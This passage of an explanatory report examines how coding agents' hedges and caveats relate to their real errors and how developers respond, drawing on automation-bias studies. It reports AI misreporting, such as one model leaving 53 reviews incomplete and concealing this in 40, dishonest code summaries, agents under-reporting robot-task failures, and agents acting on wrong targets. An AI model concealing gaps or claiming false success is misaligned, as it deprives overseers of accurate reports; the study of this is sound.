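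The researchers had planted defects in the files, so their counts also show whether caveats appeared in the reviews where agents missed more defects. Agents missed 77% of the defects in reviews where they admitted a gap and 45% in the others. Reviews with such caveats accounted for 22% of the missed defects and 6% of those found, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, well above the weak flag's. Some of this difference arises because one task, a review of mathematical proofs, had both more caveats and defects that were harder to spot.

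A caveat about coverage was therefore worth heeding, but its absence gave little assurance that a review had found every defect, since 78% of the missed defects were in reviews without one. These rates probably don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require long, thorough reviews.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. On factual questions, however, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its code were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 left 53 reviews incomplete and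 failed to disclose this in 40 of them. A model can evidently improve a great deal on one test of honest reporting and still do badly on another.

One result from robot control is more encouraging. In *CodeActionBench* (September 2026), agents wrote code to move objects with a robot and then reported whether they had succeeded. Each system made 75 attempts. The one built on OpenAI's Astra failed 20 times and reported 14 of those failures (70%). It claimed success in three of the others and made no claim in the remaining three. It also correctly claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts, so its reports of failure matched real errors more closely than the sharp flag did. Two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models reported only 37% and 29% of their failures.

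One likely reason for Astra's good result is that these agents could see from camera images whether an object had ended up in the right place. A coding agent can't see whether a customer will be charged twice, but it can run a test that simulates the payment, and the doubts it flags after doing so may match its real errors more closely. None of these studies tested that directly.

### Flags from a separate checker

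A developer can also get useful flags from a source other than the agent that did the work. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of that agent's work, and asked it to find claims that the record contradicted or didn't support. With a one-sentence request, it caught 60% of these claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, nearly the same rates as the sharp flag. When the researchers added guidance based on common kinds of misreporting, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 2%, with a precision of 91%.

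One report, for instance, said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The guided checker flagged the claim, but the simpler one missed it. The developer can act on such a flag quickly because it points to a sentence in the report and the evidence against it.

These flags cover only errors in the report. If an agent accurately describes a change that contains a bug neither it nor its tests detected, the record may hold nothing that contradicts the report. The checker could catch a false claim that the integration tests had passed, but it might well miss a wrong assumption about the retry timer. The researchers also didn't test how developers respond to the flags.

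Checking whether flags fall on the real errors is harder in the reports that research agents write, because open-ended reports have no answer key. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that attaches confidence scores to individual claims, and tested its calibration on a set of research questions instead. Its calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than the best of six older models, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. The test didn't measure how many of the low-confidence claims in a real report are false.

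### How much better aim would settle

Whether hedges fall on real errors explains much of the disagreement between the three views. In the puzzle experiment, people made better decisions when hedges fell on known errors, as those who expect hedges to make people careful would predict. When the same hedge was placed based on the model's own uncertainty, people seem to have discounted right and wrong moves alike, as the third view predicts.

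If flags mostly fall on correct work, that would also explain why people might stop responding to hedges over time. With the weak flag, about seven of every eight checks find no fault. Suppose the developer checked flagged changes at a rate equal to the flag's precision, as most people did with alarms in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. With the weak flag, she would check 13% of the flagged changes and find, on average, fewer than one of the six flagged faults. With the sharp flag, she would check 57% and find three or four.

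But more accurate flags wouldn't solve the whole problem. The students in the app-store experiment became less responsive even to accurate warnings, and informative scores didn't clearly improve people's decisions in either the census experiment or the medical one.

A sharper flag could make developers more likely to rely on flags instead of checking. With the sharp flag, 95.5% of the unflagged changes are sound, so the developer has good reason to merge them unread, but the four faults among them would then reach customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a fault does. If a fault could charge a customer twice, checking the unflagged changes as well may be justified.

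## Whether past success overrides a stated doubt

Suppose the developer has used the same agent for a year, and almost everything she merged has worked. It now submits a change to the shop's payment code with the note "I'm not certain about the retry timer". The note is a reason to open the file, but she might not bother because the agent's earlier work was so reliable. If people usually give more weight to an agent's record than to its stated doubts, those doubts will help users of the most reliable agents least.

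### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is a tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

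Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias as a closely related problem of attention that produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

If the agent's change also breaks refunds and the summary doesn't mention them, the developer who merges it makes an error of omission. If the agent blames the retry timer, but a log she could open contains evidence that the payment button is at fault, she makes an error of commission by accepting the diagnosis. A hedge on the diagnosis might prevent the second error, but it can't prevent the first, because an agent doesn't hedge about a problem it hasn't noticed.

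### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

In the best-known experiment on these errors, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) had 80 students complete eight short flights on a simple simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

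The researchers told the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map on the same screen, which they could use to check it, were always accurate. The table uses averages from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, to show how many events the students handled correctly. The figure marked with an asterisk is the total minus the other averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
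|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0* |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked about 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today (2000) said the results should cause alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because they responded correctly to about 11 more events when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. At these rates, the aid would have helped as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that people would rely just as much on a worse aid, which they probably wouldn't.

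On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who thought it made more errors followed fewer of its wrong instructions (r = −.44). However, they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had caught more of the wrong instructions would have remembered more of them.

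Skitka also describes a second experiment, with 144 students, that tested several remedies. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. This made no detectable difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member or telling students during training that they must verify every instruction. Students whose training explained both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many of the events that the aid missed.

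"Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it was more like the disclaimer under a chatbot's text box than an agent's hedge about a particular file. The result is evidence that a constant reminder won't overcome people's reliance on an aid that is usually right. It doesn't show what would happen if the reminder appeared only when the aid was uncertain.

### When errors become rare

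People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A reviewer can therefore miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if she looks at every change. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did.

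Part of this effect can be a sensible adjustment. Suppose each change leaves the developer with some degree of suspicion, and faulty changes arouse more of it on average. Let *d* be the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and *e* the share of changes that are faulty. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and rejecting a good change is as bad as accepting a faulty one, she makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting a change when her suspicion is above this threshold, measured from the average for good changes:

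threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d

With *d* = 2, the table shows what happens to 1,000 changes as the agent improves.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Faulty changes caught | Faulty changes accepted | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 5% | 32% | 34 | 6 |

The developer is equally able to tell faulty changes from good ones in both rows. With the better agent, she needs stronger evidence before she rejects a change, so she catches a much smaller share of the faults. Even so, fewer faulty changes reach customers, because the better agent makes far fewer. If accepting a faulty change were 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one, she should use the same lower threshold with the better agent as with the worse one, and she would still catch 84% of its faults.

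Whether an improved agent leaves customers safer depends on how much its error rate falls and how much less often the reviewer catches the remaining errors. If she used to catch 80% of errors and the agent now makes a fifth as many, customers would be no worse off even if she stopped checking. If errors only halved and her catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, more errors would reach customers than before.

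These sums count all faults equally. As an agent improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes first, so those that remain could be harder to spot or do more damage. When faults are rare, the developer also gets little practice at recognising them.

### Professionals given wrong advice

In one mammography experiment, experts followed a system that had just been right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated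 correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them. A comparison group that saw some early mistakes would have made it possible to tell. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested reducing the bias by showing the probability of each AI output, but the experiment didn't test this.

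Radiologists may also look less when an AI system finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on these cases less and for less time. Complacency would produce this pattern. Unlike most of these experiments, the study recorded attention as well as decisions.

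*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

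Doctors who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group that received flawed recommendations. The 76.1% figure includes three cases with no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group that received flawed recommendations made the right first choice in about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

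The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have learned to question it and don't have to use it. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also provides little evidence about past success, because the researchers didn't vary how reliable ChatGPT had seemed beforehand. Nor did it test how doctors respond to flawed advice that includes a hedge. The doctors had to find the errors by comparing the advice with the case, as the developer must when an agent is wrong without expressing doubt.

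### When the record and the hedge disagree

An agent's good record and its hedge can both be accurate, because the record is evidence of how often the agent is wrong in general, while the hedge is evidence about one piece of work. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are faulty. If its hedges identify faults as well as the sharp flag described earlier, a hedged change has about a 39% chance of being faulty. If they do no better than the weak flag, the chance is only about 7%.

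A good record should outweigh a poorly aimed hedge but not a well-aimed one. In the model of the suspicious developer, a well-aimed hedge would also undo most of the prevalence effect. She would lower her threshold for the hedged change, which would raise her chance of catching a fault in it from 32% to 78%. A poorly aimed hedge would raise it only to 37%. This assumes that the hedge and her own suspicion are based on different clues.

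In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin (2022) studied how laypeople responded to several indicators of a machine-learning model's performance at once. The model's confidence affected how accurate people believed it to be. But its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform.

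This is the most direct evidence that a track record can outweigh a statement of confidence. However, it concerns whether people followed predictions, not whether they looked for evidence.

People also judge a system by how reliable its past expressions of confidence were. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet on an AI system's answers. Just a few answers with misleading confidence damaged people's trust and their results, and recovery was very slow. Wrong answers given with high confidence had different effects from right answers given with low confidence. The trivia players in the Marvin experiments likewise made worse use of accurate wording after five confident errors.

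These findings are consistent if people judge separately how often a system is right and how far to trust its stated confidence. The developer gathers evidence for the second judgment slowly. If 2% of the agent's changes are faulty and it hedges on 60% of those, 200 changes will include about four faults, of which only two or three carry a hedge. She learns that those hedges were right only if she finds the faults or they later cause trouble, but she sees every hedge on a change that turns out to be fine. So even if a reliable agent's hedges are useful, its users may have little chance to learn that.

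Hearing about other people's bad experiences may not offset this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

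The survey can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because developers who approve actions without looking may be more likely to run into problems and remember them. All the answers were also self-reported. But the results don't support the idea that general knowledge of the risks leads developers to check more.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code provides some evidence that experience doesn't simply make people inattentive. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

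Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If this is right, fewer manual approvals don't reliably indicate complacency. Watching for trouble may also be a better use of attention than approving every command, since few of Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped a dangerous one.

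The increase in interruptions doesn't necessarily show that people became more vigilant. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Part of the increase could therefore come from people interrupting the agent where they would once have rejected an action. People also interrupt for other reasons. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the person had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

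Longer turns also offer more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. The paper defines expertise as apparent knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. But if long-term use brought a similar increase, interruptions per action would have fallen from about 1% to 0.75%.

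The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users from the start. Those who found the agent unreliable, or disliked giving it freedom, may have stopped using it earlier. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to tell whether their habits changed.

In the later study, users with more expertise delegated more and got better results. Sessions that Claude rated as novice reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novice ones and 15% of expert ones still reached verified success. People can therefore delegate more without losing control of the work. However, Claude judged expertise partly by what people asked it to verify, so people who checked well were more likely to count as experts.

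Verified success is also a poor measure of whether people catch hidden faults. It requires some hard evidence in the session, such as passing tests or committed code, but complacency would do its harm through faults that this evidence can miss. If the developer merged the payment change without reading it and it later charged customers twice, the session could still count as a verified success.

The survey by Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by being more careful in other ways. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also gave approval without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. The survey didn't measure how well developers noticed problems while an agent was working, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's interpretation. But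 it suggests that experienced users' extra interruptions are not part of a generally more careful approach.

Researchers could tell complacency from better monitoring by planting the same faults in agents' work for new and experienced users and comparing the share each group catches. If experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but caught at least as many faults, they would have found a better way to monitor. The faults should include some that the agent expresses doubt about and some that it doesn't. Experienced users might catch the first kind but miss the second, because people who let an agent run depend partly on it to stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

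## How the form, place and timing of a signal matter

Suppose the agent is right to doubt its change to the retry timer. It could shade the doubtful line, score the whole change at 60%, add a sentence to the summary, or ask the developer a question before it writes any code. Even if the model gets no better at recognising its mistakes, the designers' choice among these options may determine whether the developer notices the doubt and knows what to do about it.

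### What to mark

The most relevant experiment concerns code completion, in which a model suggests code for a programmer to accept or edit. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a technology company three short Python tasks, with ten minutes for each. Each task came with a flawed suggestion from Codex, a 2022 model (not OpenAI's later agent of the same name). One suggestion was plain, and the other two each had a different kind of highlighting.

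One kind marked the words and symbols that Codex had given a low probability when it wrote them. The other marked those that a programmer was most likely to change. To find these, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same suggestions, six to each suggestion, and marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. Both kinds marked about 200 characters in total.

| Measure | No marks | Marks on low-probability code | Marks on code likely to be edited |
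|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked code that people changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

Marking low-probability code had no reliable benefit. When the marks were on code likely to be edited, people worked faster, added less code and made more targeted edits. The time saving was statistically significant only compared with the low-probability marks, and narrowly missed significance compared with no marks (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

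The two kinds of marks fall in different places because a model can give a correct word a low probability when other words would also work. For example, many names would do for a new variable, so any one of them has a low probability. In one task, the low-probability marks fell on correct, ordinary words such as "if" and "return". The code's main error was adding a stray zero to every answer, and the edit-based highlighting marked only that error.

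People changed 64.7% of the code covered by edit-based marks, compared with 46.5% when the marks were not shown. Low-probability marks made less difference, raising the share of code changed from 23.2% to 26.1%. One programmer recalled that there were so many low-probability marks that they became noise, "so I completely ignored it".

The edit-based marks are a best case for highlighting. They were based on corrections people had already made to the same code, so they were close to an answer key, which no agent has for new work. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of users' edits, but note that it would miss errors people rarely catch. The highlighted code suggestions were also far shorter than a 14-file change.

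The marks don't seem to have made programmers edit unmarked code less. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they changed about 13% of the code outside the edit-based marks whether or not they could see the marks. They may still have read that code less carefully, since several said they took unmarked code to be correct.

A mark also can't cover missing code. If the agent's payment change lacks a check for a second press of the payment button, there is no faulty line to shade. In the task with the stray zero, removing the zero was enough to pass every test, but the program still mishandled one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit-based marks submitted the code in that state, as did two of the eleven with no marks. These numbers are too small to show whether the marks made this mistake more likely.

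In interviews, the programmers generally disliked having one score for a whole suggestion, because it wouldn't help them find the error. One expected to discard and rewrite code that got a low score, which would mean rejecting it without checking it. Some suggested marking individual lines, or blocks of code that do one job, to avoid both an uninformative overall score and what one programmer called "a sea of color".

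### Marking a fact

The same kind of probability worked much better on car measurements. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing their ratios of cargo space to length. Everyone used a search tool built on GPT-3. Some saw plain answers, while others saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Some of this second group also saw the more probable measurements in green.

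The researchers made the tool reliable in the first two tasks but prone to error in its first answer to the third. On the third task, 26% of the people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks.

The colours also led people to ask follow-up questions, mostly when the answer was wrong. Among people who saw colours and put the whole comparison into their first question, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second task, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Among 19 people who asked the same kind of first question but saw plain answers, only two followed up on each task, although all 19 got a wrong answer on the third.

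Probability may be more useful here because a car has only one correct length. A low probability for that number is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact, whereas a variable name often has a low probability because other names would work equally well. An agent might therefore do better to mark a specific claim, such as the wait time before a retry, than to shade every improbable word.

However, checking was unusually rewarding in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the third task. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get the right answer. People also checked by returning to the same tool instead of opening an independent source. A developer who asks her agent to look at the timer again may get the same mistake.

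### Words, numbers and colours

People disagree about whether they want uncertainty expressed in numbers. Most of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. But the interviewees interpreted the percentages in different ways, including as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, and how closely it followed its source. The programmers in the code-completion study almost unanimously rejected exact numbers, because they thought a number meant little without context and took too much attention.

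Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers clearly prefer colours to numbers, but their evidence is weak. They ran design sessions with three professional designers, interviewed five developers, and then showed two mock-ups to 153 other developers. One put a yellow signal on an automatic completion, with a note that appeared when the user pointed at it. The other shaded less reliable lines yellow in a panel of generated code. The shaded lines appealed to 76 developers and the signal on completions to 55, while 17 wanted neither.

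Both mock-ups used colour and neither contained a number, so the survey couldn't test whether developers prefer colour or numbers. The case against numbers comes from the five interviews, in which developers wanted reasons more than scores. The survey also measured opinions of still pictures, and both designs got a median rating of only 3 out of 5 for usefulness.

The experiment by Warren and colleagues did compare labels with percentages. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with one of these:

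- no indicator
- a label saying "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons and a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Both right and wrong answers could come with high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The form of the indicator did not reliably change the size of this gap. People trusted answers with percentages slightly less than those with labels or source icons.

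Lower trust isn't a good reason to avoid percentages, because many of the answers were wrong and trusting them less might help people. The small gap between 3.77 and 3.62 is more informative. It suggests that a single mark on an answer, whatever its form, has little influence on people's opinion of that answer.

### Showing degrees of doubt

Older research suggests that signals with several levels can help people. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had people track a target while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a problem. An automated monitor signalled how likely a problem was, using either a coloured light or a synthetic voice. These graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

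To see what a graded flag can add, suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty, and the agent marks each change red or amber or leaves it unmarked.

| Mark | Faulty changes | Correct changes | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Amber | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| None | 3 | 75 | 4% |

With only one colour, the designer must either mark just the six red changes, which leaves six faults unmarked, or mark all 22, of which only 32% are faulty. With two colours, the developer can choose which changes to check. She might check only the red changes to a colour scheme but all 22 changes to a payment system. Similarly, some programmers in the code-completion study liked shading of different strengths because it would help them decide where to start in a long piece of code.

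The levels have to reflect real differences in risk, but agents' confidence scores often barely do. In that case, five shades of yellow would suggest more precision than the scores have.

Probabilities can also be easier to use when shown as counts. Michael Fernandes, Logan Walls and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, by asking people to decide when to catch a bus. Some saw only a predicted arrival time, while others saw 50 dots along a timeline, each marking an equally likely arrival time. They could count the dots before a given minute to judge the chance of missing the bus. With the dots, people's decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than with the prediction alone. The dots also worked better than written probabilities.

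An agent could use this format by saying that about 17 of its last 20 changes of this kind worked, which is less ambiguous than "85%". But the developer can often run a test, whereas a passenger has to act on the odds because they can't find out in advance when the bus will come. Counts may therefore help her most when she is deciding whether a test is worth running, or when none is available. They don't guarantee better decisions, since the census experiment also used counts and found no clear improvement.

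### Beside the line or in the summary

None of these experiments compares marking a doubtful line of code with stating the same doubt in a closing summary. A hedge in the summary may get lost among routine sentences, and the developer still has to find the code it refers to. A mark beside the line avoids both problems, but she will see it only if she opens the file, and she may decide from the summary not to read any code.

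Doubts about missing code fit better in the summary, because there may be no line to attach them to. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something is likely to be missing, but the agent would have to know roughly where the missing code belongs.

A sensible compromise is to state the doubt in the summary and link it to the relevant line. The chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar for sources. They preferred an excerpt tied to a particular claim, which they could open within the conversation, over a link that left them to search a page. These are only preferences, and several interviewees admitted they might not check a source when they were in a hurry.

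### When to interrupt

People may pay less attention to a doubt raised in the middle of other work than to one raised just after a task ends. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work. An assistant in their code editor offered suggestions when a request looked ambiguous, when the developer had declined an AI edit, and when the developer had just committed a change (recorded it in the project's history). Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit and dismissed 62% of those that followed a declined edit.

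Timing probably contributed to this difference, but other things varied too. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a reason to dismiss its next idea. Developers spent less time interpreting these unprompted suggestions than answers they had asked for (45 seconds versus 101). Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the developers' thinking, but it could equally mean that developers read them less closely. The suggestions also offered improvements to the code rather than expressing doubt about it.

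Like a commit, a handover comes at the end of a piece of work, so it seems a good moment for most caveats. But the agent has to raise some doubts sooner. For example, if it isn't sure whether a database table is unused, it has to say so before deleting the table.

Agents don't reliably stop at such moments. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a July 2026 study, tested five set-ups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in running software systems. It found that unclear instructions about what to act on were the main source of actions on the wrong target. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on whether the agents overstepped.

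### A question before the work

When an agent doesn't know what the developer wants, it can ask before it starts, or guess and mention the guess when it hands over the work. Asking early can prevent a lot of wasted work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each task they gave to AI agents, then supplied it at a chosen point in the run. The table shows the share of tasks involving software tools on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

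| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with a missing goal didn't know exactly what to produce, and an agent with a missing input didn't know which data to use. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by 30% of the way through the task, while other kinds of information stayed useful for longer. The samples were small. On a set of real coding tasks, agents that learned a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it.

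When Gulati and colleagues let models ask questions on their own initiative, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. For the two models that asked, the first question came on average about halfway through the session or slightly earlier. That may be too late to save the work, and a caveat given when the agent hands over its work comes even later.

Designers can prompt agents to ask sooner. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent rates how much a request leaves unspecified and must ask for clarification when the rating passes a set threshold. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) divides the work among several agents, separating the search for missing information from the coding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of a set of vaguely described coding tasks, while a single agent solved 61.2%.

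The vagueness in such tests can be artificial. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite real reports of software problems with less detail, so that the researchers had a full version for comparison. A real developer may be vague because she hasn't decided what she wants, in which case no complete answer exists.

Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. It describes a method that collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On a benchmark of coding tasks, the method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did, and struck a better balance between missing questions and asking needless ones.

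### What questions do to later checking

All these tests used simulated answers, so they show whether questions improve the agent's work but not how they affect the person who reviews it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the reviewer in *Is That Clear?*, where 180 people each read an AI assistant's advice on three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement that stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing the advice with the requirement.

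| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Discrimination | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% |

Questions increased people's acceptance of sound and faulty answers by similar amounts. People also spent less time on the answers and reported less need to double-check them. The difference in opening sources could be due to chance. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups.

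People accepted more faulty answers when the assistant had asked them questions, and most of the increase came from faults close to what it had asked about. In one example, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves and followed their choice, but recommended a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60% of answers with a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. When the fault was in the part that no question had covered, they accepted 43%, close to the 39% among people who got no questions.

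People may have felt that answering a question settled that part of the decision. Or they may have liked the answer more because it followed their preference, which would be reasonable. They did request fewer changes based on taste (11% of answers against 19%). Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations. A third group that answered the questions but received advice that ignored their replies could have helped, although that would probably have annoyed them.

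If the result carries over to coding, a developer who has told the agent that a refund should cancel the order may look less closely at the refund code. But the code could follow her instruction and still refund the wrong amount, so an agent that asks a question before the work may still need to add a caveat afterwards. Many doubts also arise only during the work. For example, an agent can't know in advance that it will fail to reproduce the double charge.

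### Rewriting a vague caveat

The original summary read "I think the duplicates come from the retry timer, but I'm not certain." The agent could instead write:

> In retry.py, line 48, I raised the wait before a second payment attempt from 5 to 30 seconds. If the bank takes longer than 30 seconds to reply, the shop may still charge the customer twice. I have not tested this. You can check this by delaying the test bank's reply by 40 seconds. The customer should be charged once.

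The exact description of the change has the best experimental support. In the puzzle experiment, a similar description helped people reject wrong moves even though the AI hadn't detected its mistakes.

The evidence for giving the line number is more indirect. Programmers made better-aimed edits when marks showed them where to look, but those marks came from people who had already fixed the code. The 30-second limit is a single fact the developer can question, like a number marked in red in the car searches. Those red numbers led about half of the people to ask again, though a second answer was easy to get.

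When an agent writes "I have not tested this", the person checking its work learns which evidence is missing. The file-review tests from September 2026 suggest that such admissions are worth taking seriously, but those tests had no human readers.

No experiment described here tested the last part of the rewrite, which suggests a check and gives its expected result. People ignored fewer alarms when they had a way to check them, which is a reason to expect the suggested check to help. But the agent chose a test for the cause it suspects, so the test could pass even if the duplicates have another cause.

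## Whether checking is cheap enough to follow the signal

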